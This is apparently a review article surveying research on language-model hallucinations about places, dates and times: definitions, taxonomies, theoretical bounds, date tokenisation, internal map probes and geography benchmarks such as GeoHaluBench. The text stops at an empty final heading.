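# Hallucination in language models' answers about places and times, and the case for adding context where errors are costly

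## What counts as a hallucination about a place or a time

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. Hallucinations about places and times include a railway station that does not exist, a treaty placed in the wrong decade, a miscounted number of days, and outdated opening hours. These errors are hard to notice largely because a false street name reads as smoothly as a true one.

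A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To answer a question, it computes how probable each possible token is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, points out that factual accuracy is not the explicit goal of this procedure. The model stores what it retains from training in its numerical weights, and researchers call this parametric knowledge. The training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The weights do not change when a clinic later moves or a timetable changes, and the basic procedure does not include checking a map or a clock.

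Many remedies add context, which is any information supplied along with the question, such as map data, retrieved records or today's date. Grounding means basing the answer on outside data or on another program's computation. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for relevant text and puts it in the prompt before the model answers. In a tool call, the model outputs a request to an outside program, such as a map database or a calendar calculator, and then uses the result.

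A spatial signal is anything in a question or record that indicates where, such as a place name, an address or coordinates. A temporal signal is anything that indicates when, such as a date, a period or the word "now". Adding a place name to a question provides only a little context, because it narrows down the location but gives no facts about distances or opening hours.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to the text

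*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

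Faithfulness is the agreement of an answer with the supplied material. An answer can also be faithful but false. If the prompt contains last winter's bus timetable, an answer that follows it can send the reader to a stop where no bus comes. The word "hallucination" first referred to unfaithful output. Liu and colleagues trace it from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarisation and then to fluent falsehoods produced without a source text. The definition in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), covers both senses.

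Definitions of hallucination disagree about outdated answers. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the prompt. They treat truth about the world as a separate matter, which they call "factuality". In their example, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Paris had hosted the Games by the time they wrote, so the answer was wrong, but they do not count it as a hallucination because the training data supported it. They do count a confident description of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) still uses this narrower definition.

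Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) had taken the opposite view in *The Dawn After the Dark*, where they listed "outdatedness" as one of six types of hallucination. In their example, a model trained on text from before 2021 names Donald Trump as the president of the United States, when the right answer was Joe Biden. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the same answer is true again.

Bang and colleagues have a practical reason for separating hallucinations from outdated answers. A model can hallucinate less, in their sense, by declining to answer, which requires no added knowledge, whereas correcting an outdated answer requires new information. The distinction seems right for deciding how to fix errors. But it doesn't matter to someone who arrives at a closed clinic because of a wrong answer, and a definition meant for judging harm has to include outdated answers.

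Liu and colleagues propose defining hallucination against an explicit reference world W, which may be a document, a database or the real world. A policy P determines which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Let C(y) be the set of checkable claims in an answer y. Each claim is true, false or unknown, and y contains a hallucination exactly when at least one claim in C(y) is false. Unknown claims do not count, so this definition is narrower than one that includes unsupported statements. The view V describes how much of W is available to the model, and retrieval works by expanding V. For questions about places and times, W needs a date, because "Tokyo" is right for the world of 2023 and wrong for the world of 2025.

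### One question, five errors

Suppose someone asks a model, "Is the nearest clinic open now?" The answer depends on where the person is and what time it is, but the question includes neither, so a model that answers anyway has guessed both.

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimated that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard English question set, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks them. The answer to "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" is "first" in Tokyo and "third" in Shanghai. Test collections probably understate how often questions depend on an unstated place, because annotators often reject such questions as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi had to create them by deleting place names from existing questions.

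A model without a date in its prompt defaults to a particular current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that models tuned to follow instructions place the current year within a year of the cutoff of their later training data. Putting a different year in the prompt changed the year the models gave when asked outright 94.6% of the time, but it changed the year implied by their verb tenses (whether "In 2024 there" continues with "was" or "will") only 1.7% of the time.

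A person who says "I'm in Newport" may mean Newport in Wales or Newport in Rhode Island, and a model that picks the wrong one has made an error of reference. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (Horde-Vo, Duckham and He, 2026) gives the example of Sydney, which may be in Australia or Canada. The traditional remedy is a gazetteer, an index that links place names to particular places and their locations. Geocoding turns a name or address into coordinates, and reverse geocoding does the opposite.

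The GDELT Project's *Generative AI Experiments* reports that 33% of locations worldwide share their name with another location, as do 40% within the United States and 9.7% within the United Kingdom. It also reports a test of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on "Champaign", which is a well-known city in Illinois and a county in Ohio. Given a sentence about a man who went to school in Champaign near Plumwood, GPT-4 correctly put Plumwood in Ohio but put Champaign in Illinois, 276 miles away, although the Ohio one was 24 miles away. It chose Illinois again when the text stated that the man had never left Ohio. It gave the Ohio coordinates when the text said more emphatically that he was born in Ohio, died in Ohio and never once left, but returned to Illinois when that sentence was moved after the mention of Champaign.

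These are a handful of trials on a model that far stronger ones have replaced, and it is less natural to describe someone as going to school in a county than in a city. The trials still isolate the error well. GPT-4 had both places in its parametric knowledge and identified Ohio when asked directly which state the text meant, but its geocoding answer did not use the clue in the prompt.

Even when it is clear which Newport is meant, the model may name a clinic that was never there or put a real one on the wrong street. Both errors are false recall. *HAD* (2025), a scheme for detecting hallucinations, distinguishes between real facts wrongly recalled and invented entities. This distinction helps in diagnosing the model's error but matters less to a patient looking for the clinic.

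An outdated answer looks similar to a hallucination from the user's side. For example, a model might give a real clinic's hours from last year, before the clinic stopped opening on Saturdays. Those hours would match an old web page, whereas an invented clinic would not, and old pages tend to stay online.

Finally, suppose the prompt gives every fact the model needs: the person's coordinates, the coordinates and opening hours of two clinics, and the current time, 17:40. The model still has to compare two distances and work out whether 17:40 is before closing. If it picks the farther clinic or makes a one-hour mistake converting between time zones, it has made a computation error, which more facts about the clinics would not have prevented.

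These errors can hide one another. A model may assume the wrong town, recall a clinic's hours there correctly and answer "yes, until six", and anyone who checks that clinic's hours will find no error. A specific enough place name identifies "here" and the right Newport. The model still needs a current record for the Saturday closing time, and that record does not provide distances.

### Where general taxonomies put these errors

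General classifications of hallucinations were not designed around questions about places and times, and they sometimes put such errors in unexpected categories. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) has one category for errors of place and another for errors of time. A "geographic erratum" attaches an event to the wrong location, as when a British prime minister on a trip to India visits the Pentagon. A "time wrap" fuses events from different periods, as when Barack Obama appears as US president during the war in Ukraine. (This example is arguable. Fighting in eastern Ukraine began in 2014, when Obama was in office, so the sentence may once have been true.) Wrong dates are classed as "numeric nuisance", along with wrong ages and sums of money, so the count of time wraps omits an unknown number of them. In text from 15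 models, annotators marked 18,812 sentences as geographic errata and 12,170 as time wraps.

Other schemes put place and time in one category. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) has a "circumstance error" that covers wrong locations and wrong times. *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark, uses "spatiotemporal error" for incorrect information about the time and space of an event. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that the 16 models they tested were most prone to this error and to wrong entities, but a combined category cannot show whether the errors concerned places or dates. It also overlaps with their "relation error", which covers false relations of space and time, so a claim that one battle came before another could fit either category. GeoHaluBench, which covers only geography, sorts errors by entity, relation and attribute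 instead.

Cossio has a class for errors about time, "temporal disorientation", which covers outdated, anachronistic and otherwise mistimed facts, but no equivalent for place. The example given is a claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Murakami has never won it, so the claim is false regardless of the year. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same sentence, with the year 2023, as their example of an ordinary wrong answer to a factual question. Cossio also repeats an estimate that temporal disorientation makes up 12% of hallucinations, but this figure means little if the class can include any false sentence with a date.

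The newest of these schemes comes from *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers. It separates date errors from location errors, but it also includes an "event error" for events assigned to the wrong time or place, which overlaps with both. When asked which city was the Capital of Arab Culture for 2024, the model answered Setif, in Algeria, instead of the verified answer, Tripoli, in Lebanon. The scheme classifies this as a temporal error, although the model got the city wrong.

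| Scheme | Wrong place | Wrong date | Wrong order in time | Outdated fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawte and colleagues | geographic erratum | numeric nuisance | time wrap, if periods mix | no class |
| Li and colleagues | entity error | entity error | relation error | outdatedness |
| Zhang and colleagues | spatiotemporal error | spatiotemporal error | relation or spatiotemporal error | no class |
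| Cossio | factual error | temporal disorientation | temporal disorientation | temporal disorientation |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | location or event error | date or event error | date error | no class |

None of the five has a class for an unstated "here" or "now", and none separates a miscounted duration from a misremembered one. Alansari and Luqman list the answer 50 to the sum 5+5×5 (the correct answer is 30) as a faithfulness hallucination, under "logical inconsistency", though most people would call it a mistake in arithmetic. Liu and colleagues object to stretching the term this way, and write that they "do not call every wrong answer a hallucination".

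Research on images and video uses similar terms for different problems. In *Geo3R*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "spatial reasoning hallucination" for errors in judging the layout of objects in a picture. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026) uses "spatiotemporal" for errors about the order, duration and frequency of events in a video clip.

Some hallucinations are hard to classify. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) applied the scheme of Rawte and colleagues to answers drawn from documents and found some hallucinations that fitted none of its categories. Bekhouche and colleagues measured how well their expert annotators and independent reviewers agreed, using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination and 0.80 for which of the 22 detailed types it was.

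## Why models get places and dates wrong: theory and studies of their internals

Of the errors in the clinic example, false recall has the most developed explanation. This statistical explanation predicts mistakes even from a model trained on flawless text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

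### Facts that follow no pattern

A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. In their definition, each question has a fixed set of possible answers, each equally likely to be correct, and the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. In this setting, the training text contains only correct answers and some "I don't know" responses. A model can memorise the facts in that text, but they don't help it work out a fact that is missing.

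The proof uses the model as a classifier. For a question with m wrong answers, it labels an answer "valid" if the model assigns it a probability above 1/m and "error" otherwise. It then tests these labels on an even mix of true answers and random wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false answers is at least roughly twice the rate of wrong labels. For a birthday that never appeared in training, the labels can be right no more than about half the time, so a model that always answers will be wrong nearly every time.

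How often will such questions come up? A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts seen exactly once. If many species in a bird survey turned up only once, there are probably many more that did not turn up at all. Let N be the number of training examples, and let the singleton rate, sr, be the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by N. If ten statements about birthdays consist of eight about Einstein's and one each about two other people's, sr is 0.2. With a probability of at least 99%,

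err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of false answers when each question is asked as often as it appeared in training, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces answers that it gives a probability above 1/m and how often those answers occur in the training text. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to keep δ small, because training would already have scaled those probabilities up or down if doing so improved the predictions.

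Suppose the training text has 100 million statements of street addresses, 20 million of them for places whose address appears only once, and each question has at least 1,000 plausible wrong answers. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.002 − 0.015 − δ, so a well-calibrated model would give a false address at least 18% of the time. The result is almost the same for the day and month on which a shop first opened, where there are 364 wrong answers. With only 10,000 statements the third term is 0.90 and the bound says nothing useful. It is also empty for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clinic opens on Saturdays, because m is 1 and the second term is 2. (Kalai and colleagues treat questions with few options separately.)

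Kalai had proved a simpler version with Santosh Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without prompts or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) restates that result, saying that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the "missing mass", the total probability of the facts that never appeared in training. The number of facts that appeared only once matters because it indicates how many others never appeared, although a model may memorise the once-seen facts themselves.

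Real addresses only partly fit the definition. House numbers run in order along a street, so a model can partly infer an address from its neighbours, and it might guess a station's opening year from the other stations on the line. The house number of a particular pharmacy is closer to arbitrary, as is the exact day a bridge opened. The theorem also weights questions by how often they occur in the training text, so the error rate is likely to be higher than the bound suggests for people who ask about obscure places more often than the web covers them. It leaves out errors in the training text, where an old address copied across dozens of web directories looks like a well-attested fact.

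The theorem covers only base models, which have gone through pretraining and no later training, so it does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a badly calibrated model of text. Later training could push models toward saying "I don't know" when they lack an answer, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit, so a guess like "September 30" has a better expected score than abstaining. They propose penalizing wrong answers enough that a model would score better by abstaining when its confidence is below a stated threshold.

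A larger model trained on the same text would not remove this cause, because it still could not learn an address that the text doesn't contain. Reasoning cannot derive an arbitrary fact either, though it may help a model identify an answer as a guess. Adding data does work, but only for the facts added, and the data would need continual updating as new shops open.

### Places with little written about them

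Models recall facts about a place better the more often their training data mentions it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) took the questions in several standard sets and counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Accuracy rose with that count in models of up to 176 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The evidence was causal as well as correlational. The study estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few supporting documents.

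Geography follows this pattern, even within one country. *CARTE* (2026) tested models' knowledge of the regions of France. Models did better on the capital region and on national questions than on other regions, and the order was the same across three model families. The regions share a country and a main language, so the most plausible explanation is that more text exists about some than others. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced GeoHaluBench, reports worse results for Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than for large, rich cities such as New York, and attributes the gap to there being less information about them online.

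Comparisons between continents are less clear. *ListQA* (2026) found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content, but 78% of its questions concern North America, so few cover the continents where the gaps are largest. South American content was among the best answered in *ListQA*, although Sucre, in Bolivia, was one of the weak cities in the other test.

*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested familiarity more directly, using questions that link times in a starting location and a target location. It measured each place name's perplexity, or how improbable the name is as text according to a model, and took low perplexity as a sign that the name was common in training. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 53.9% of questions correctly when both names were in the second most familiar quarter and 29.9% when both were in the least familiar. Familiarity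 predicted success better than location in the West did. However, perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity because an unusual spelling can also raise it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the strongest models have often learned rarer facts but fail to retrieve them, contrary to the usual conclusion that models never learned them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts in two ways. To test storage, they showed a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test knowledge, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two from subject to answer and two from answer to subject. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it answered each of the four correctly more than half the time.

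Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then leading models, and found that they had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without "thinking", which means producing intermediate text before the answer. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not give directly. Recall also depended on the direction of the question, which is a problem for questions that begin with a place. A model may have stored the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which famous band first played there.

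This improves the outlook for better-documented places. Scale has nearly filled the gaps in storage that, according to the 2022 study, would need enormous models, and reasoning recovers a good part of what remains. However, every fact in the test comes from Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that do not change. A village pharmacy usually has no Wikipedia page, and its opening hours can change. The remedy there is still to provide more text about the pharmacy, in training or with the question.

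Labelling training text with its source may also help. *MAPLE* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on news articles labelled with their source's web address, country and continent. These models became better at giving the correct answer for a particular country, and most of the gain came from the web address alone. The benefit was also clear on three of six outside tests. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a much larger one would gain as much or would already infer the country from the article.

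### Dates and coordinates in pieces

A model receives a date as tokens, and the boundaries between tokens often don't match those between the day, month and year. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) compared how different models split 10271606, a compact American-style form of 27 October 1606. Their fragmentation score is 0 for a clean split into month, day and year, and rises with broken components, lost separators and extra tokens.

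| Model family | Pieces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal split | 10 · 27 · 1606 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | 10 · 27 · 16 · 06 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 102 · 716 · 06 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3 | 1027 · 16 · 06 | 0.40 |
| Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek | eight single digits | 0.55 |
| Llama 2, Phi 3.5 | a leading blank and eight single digits | 0.60 |

In the Llama 3 split, no piece is a month or a day, and "716" joins the end of the day to the start of the year. Across six models and four historical periods, more fragmentation correlated with lower accuracy at resolving dates (−0.61). GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2% when slashes separated day, month and year and 61.2% when there were no separators. It scored 70.5% on dates from 2010 to 2025 and 58.2% on later ones. The comparison between periods is weak evidence about the effect of tokens, because dates that split badly are often dates that training text rarely mentions.

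Models can put the pieces of a date back together. A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao trained a probe, a simple program that predicts one particular fact from the activations, to detect whether two differently written dates were the same. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the probe passed 80% accuracy at layer 4 in a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and at layer 12 in one with 0.5 billion. For dates from 2010 to 2025, it passed 80% only at layer 17 in the larger model and never did in the smaller one. Size therefore helps, but the layer 17 result only partly supports their conclusion that larger models recover dates early.

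In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) compared this explanation with a rival one, that accuracy depends on how well a model represents time internally. They took 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, and translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They wrote the dates in four formats per language, which made 15,000 questions. To measure the internal representation, they fitted a linear probe that predicts calendar values, such as the year, from the model's activations. The probe's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

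The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy in date arithmetic was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. The correlation between the ordered internal representation of time and accuracy was 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but 0.10 in Hausa. In a regression on 285,000 answers, fragmentation was the stronger predictor in Arabic and Hausa, and the representation of time was the stronger predictor in English, German and Chinese.

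Every tokeniser that Bhatia, Isa and colleagues list fragments ordinary (Gregorian) dates more in English than in Hausa, on average. GPT-4's tokeniser, for example, scores 0.23 for English and 0.12 for Hausa. These averages do not fit the explanation that Hausa dates break into worse pieces. The languages differ in how much training a model has had on the pieces. The web collection that the researchers used to compare languages holds 300 gigabytes of English and 0.3 of Hausa. Tokenisation is therefore partly another case of uneven coverage.

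The evidence is correlational, and only two languages represent the low-resource group. Some scores are also strange. GPT-4o scored 71.3% in Arabic but 54.3% in English, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 averaged 16.8% while the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 41.5%. These differences may have more to do with answer format or grading than with how the models handle time.

Coordinates have a similar problem, because their digits are a poor guide to distance. Latitudes 33.99 and 34.01 differ in every digit after the first but are only about two kilometres apart. The digits are also identical for 34.01 north and 34.01 south, which are in different hemispheres. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used text from Airbnb listings to train models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. The models recalled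 descriptions of locations in the training set best when they received coordinates as text. For areas left out of training, they did better when they received each location as a continuous code, in which nearby places have similar values.

Larger models trained on more data should make fewer errors from fragmented dates, and reasoning should reduce these errors further. Kalai and colleagues report a similar problem with letters. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which reaches the model in chunks such as "EEP", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A model can write out the year, month and day in the same way. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues asked for only the final answer, so their results may overstate the problem for models that reason first.

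### Keeping time and understanding it

Researchers commonly divide questions about time into arithmetic on dates and durations ("keeping" time) and judgements about the order and causes of events ("understanding" it). In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested whether this division matches what models learn. They trained six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on one part of a dataset, rewarding correct answers, then tested them on other parts. Scores rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on the part used in training, but changed by only −3.2 to +1.1 points on a different dataset of supposedly the same kind. Training on one part substantially improved scores on another in only one case, within a single multiple-choice dataset, and largely because the models learned to format their answers.

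Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how much each question required each of 18 abilities. It rated calculation as the single most required ability in only 15 of 8,530 training questions, and logic in only one. Training on the temporal questions raised scores for everyday and social knowledge more than scores for calculation or logic. Training on 428 hard problems unrelated to time improved calculation and logic scores but barely changed accuracy on questions about time (−0.06 points).

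They conclude that existing tests mostly reward remembering how time typically works. This finding concerns the tests as much as the models, because tests with little hard arithmetic cannot show that models do it well. It also complicates the result on internal representation, since Bhatia, Isa and colleagues drew two-thirds of their questions from two of the same collections. A model trained on more and better text might have both a cleaner internal order of years and more knowledge, and the correlation would not show which one produced the right answers. On this evidence, broader knowledge helps small models more than extra practice questions or general training in reasoning, which do little. An exploratory run with a 32-billion-parameter model gave mixed results.

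### Maps inside the model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something like a map in Llama 2, an open-weight family from Meta that newer models have since overtaken. They ran tens of thousands of items through the models (names of places, historical figures and artworks, and news headlines) and recorded the activations at each item's last token. They then fitted linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or another item's date, from those activations, and tested the probes on items left out of the fitting.

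With the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.911 for places around the world, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York City. For dates it was 0.835 for the death years of historical figures and 0.746 for the publication dates of headlines.

A probe can find geographic structure that the model itself lacks. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. Their error measure was the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, and chance would give 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the omitted countries in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates,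 which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence for a real internal geometry. They also found some evidence that the model uses such information, since fixing the value of one date-sensitive neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model changed the decade it predicted for a famous song, film and book.

An R² of 0.911 is far too low to locate an address. It leaves 8.9% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 30% of the spread of the data (the square root of 0.089). If the latitudes of the world's places had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the typical error would be 6 degrees, or more than 600 kilometres, which is small enough to tell Portugal from Poland. For places in New York, the typical error would be 80% of the spread, only slightly better than placing everything at the centre of the city. For headlines spread evenly over 2010 to 2020, an R² of 0.746 means a typical error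 of about a year and a half, which may be small enough to identify an era but not the day a treaty took effect.

Even a model with an exact internal map could get addresses wrong, because coordinates do not include street names or house numbers. Matching coordinates to addresses requires a list of largely arbitrary facts. A model can therefore place a town in the right part of France but invent the street its clinic is on. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, and the findings of Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to recall what it has stored.

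Larger models had better maps. The worst map, that of New York, improved most, with R² rising from 0.219 at 7 billion parameters to 0.359 at 70 billion. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Chu and colleagues found little sign of this in three much newer models with about 9 to 20 billion parameters. Before any training on the two cities, two of the three models described locations less accurately than a baseline that picked a random listing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a random listing already has the style of a listing, and the result does not show what the largest models contain.

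A model can learn a finer map from suitable data. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained a model on the relative positions of nearby points of interest, and a probe could then recover accurate coordinates for places it had not been trained on. Reasoning should help a model combine such relations, but it cannot make a location more precise if the model stored it only roughly. In Gurnee and Tegmark's tests, adding to the prompt that a place was in the United States or in New York City also did little or nothing to help the probe locate it more accurately.

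## Tests of what models know about places without help

Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that a base model will often be wrong about facts that follow no pattern, such as the address of a small shop. GeoHaluBench tests finished chat models on facts like these about real cities. The models get no map or search results, so they have to answer from what they learned in training.

### What GeoHaluBench asks

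*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* first builds a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. The data come from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and from a public list of places released by the company Foursquare. The graph contains points of interest such as cafés and libraries, areas such as campuses, and roads. Its links record which points lie inside which areas, which points or areas are near each other, and which roads meet each other or connect to an area. It also stores some attributes, including the address and category of a point of interest, the size and land use of an area, and the length of a road.

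Each city has 21 tasks and 2,100 multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option corresponds to a type of error. Choosing an invented place is an "entity fabrication", and denying that a real one exists is an "entity omission". The same two types apply to relations, such as whether two roads meet. A wrong address or category is an "attribute confusion".

One question is, "Which of the following is a point of interest in Beijing?" The options are Silver Spoon Cafe, Haidian Library (the correct answer) and "None of the other options". The researchers used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, to invent plausible false names such as Silver Spoon Cafe. They removed any name that was also in their graph, but this check would miss a real café that was in neither data source.

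### Scores for Beijing

The paper refers to 20 models, but its Beijing results cover 19 models and random guessing. The table below gives a selection, in percent.

| | Entities | Relations | Attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (best) | 47.7 | 49.4 | 54.0 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 43.4 | 46.8 | 43.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 44.0 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 42.9 |
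| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 36.8 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 41.3 |
| Random guessing | 41.0 | 38.8 | 26.8 | 35.5 |

The percentages imply 600 questions about entities, 1,250 about relations and 250 about attributes. GPT-4o answered about 245 of the entity questions correctly, one fewer than random guessing. Ten of the 19 models did worse than random guessing on entities.

The overall score weights the three groups equally, so the 250 attribute questions count as much as the 1,250 about relations. If every question counted equally, GPT-4o would score about 43% and random guessing 38%, so GPT-4o would lead by five points instead of eight.

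A model that knew nothing about Beijing should match random guessing, so a score well below that needs another explanation. The most likely one is that models choose "None of the other options", which is always wrong in the entity and relation questions. A cautious person who had never heard of Silver Spoon Cafe or Haidian Library might well choose it too, and GeoHaluBench would count that answer as a hallucination. The researchers found a higher ratio of omissions to fabrications than they expected, and concluded that models mostly lack knowledge rather than invent things.

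An omission can be a hallucination. In the paper's opening example, a model answers that there is no McDonald's on the Tsinghua University campus, although there is one. A similar error about a clinic could stop someone from looking for it. But a model that chooses "none" from a list of three may only be uncertain, and the test cannot distinguish uncertainty from a false belief.

This may also explain why the smallest Qwen model beat a Llama model about 800 times its size. The paper treats the result as a strong performance by a small model. But it also reports that Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters were more prone to omissions than the smaller and larger ones, so the smallest model may have chosen "none" less often.

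### When models can decline to answer

In a second version of the test, the researchers added the option "Cannot Determine" but counted it as wrong. Models that often chose it fell in the ranking. In the paper's task-by-task scores, whose averages match this version, GPT-4o scored 28.3%, down from 43.7%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 37.6%, down from 50.3%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from second-to-last place to third, although its score stayed at about 35%. The smallest Qwen model came first with 42.1%.

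Kalai and colleagues found the same flaw in most of the benchmarks they reviewed. The researchers accept that abstaining avoids errors, but argue that a model that abstains too often is unhelpful. That is a fair reason to measure how often models answer, but it doesn't justify scoring an honest "cannot determine" the same as a false address, at least in a test of hallucination.

Multiple-choice tests also do not show how a model would answer without a list of options. Someone who asks for a café in Beijing does not supply names to choose from, and the model might correctly name a famous café or invent one. Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBenchLLM*, object that yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions represent a rare situation in which only a few answers are possible. The format could also overstate what models can recall, since a correct name in the list may prompt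 recall that an open question would not. GeoHaluBench also instructed models to answer directly, which left little room for the reasoning that Calderon and colleagues found helpful for recall.

The task-by-task scores support the distinction between arbitrary facts and those that a model can infer. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right category for 80% of points of interest but the right address for only 20%. GPT-4o scored 68% and 16%. Random guessing scored about 25% on both. A model can easily guess from a name like "Ajisen Ramen Shuangjing Restaurant" that the place serves noodles, but the name gives little indication of its house number. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, and some of the address answers counted as wrong were probably abstentions.

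### Differences between cities

The evidence that models know less about Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than about large, rich cities is weaker than the paper suggests. The table below shows each city's overall score, averaged across seven models.

| City | Average of seven models (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 46.2 | 34.4 |
| Sucre | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| Beijing | 42.1 | 35.5 |
| Kabul | 40.5 | 33.6 |
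| Cairo | 40.3 | 36.9 |
| London | 39.6 | 36.9 |

New York is clearly ahead, but London is last, even though the web very likely has more text about London than about Sucre. The questions may not be equally hard, and the test does not control for this. For example, an invented café name might be easier to spot in Bolivia than in London.

In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) offer better evidence of regional gaps. They wrote 57,800 questions from a database of cities with more than 15,000 people and tested 14 models without tools, most with reasoning turned down or off. In one task, models had to name the city at a given pair of coordinates. Their average accuracy was 14.7% for North America, 11.0% for Western Europe, 3.8% for East Asia and 2.6% for South Asia. Accuracy at calculating distances and converting coordinates differed by less than nine percentage points between regions, which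 suggests that the regional gap comes from what models know about places rather than how well they handle the numbers.

Strict grading may account for part of the gap. The database represents each city as a single point, and a model gets no credit for naming a neighboring city. In one sample question, the correct answer is Canidelo, a Portuguese town across the river from Porto, so "Porto" would score zero. Such near misses are probably more common in densely settled regions, including much of South and East Asia.

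Truong and colleagues also cite WorldBench, an earlier test of models on country statistics, in which error rates were 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. Country statistics are far better documented than cafés, so the unevenness in models' knowledge is not limited to obscure places.

### Right country, wrong city

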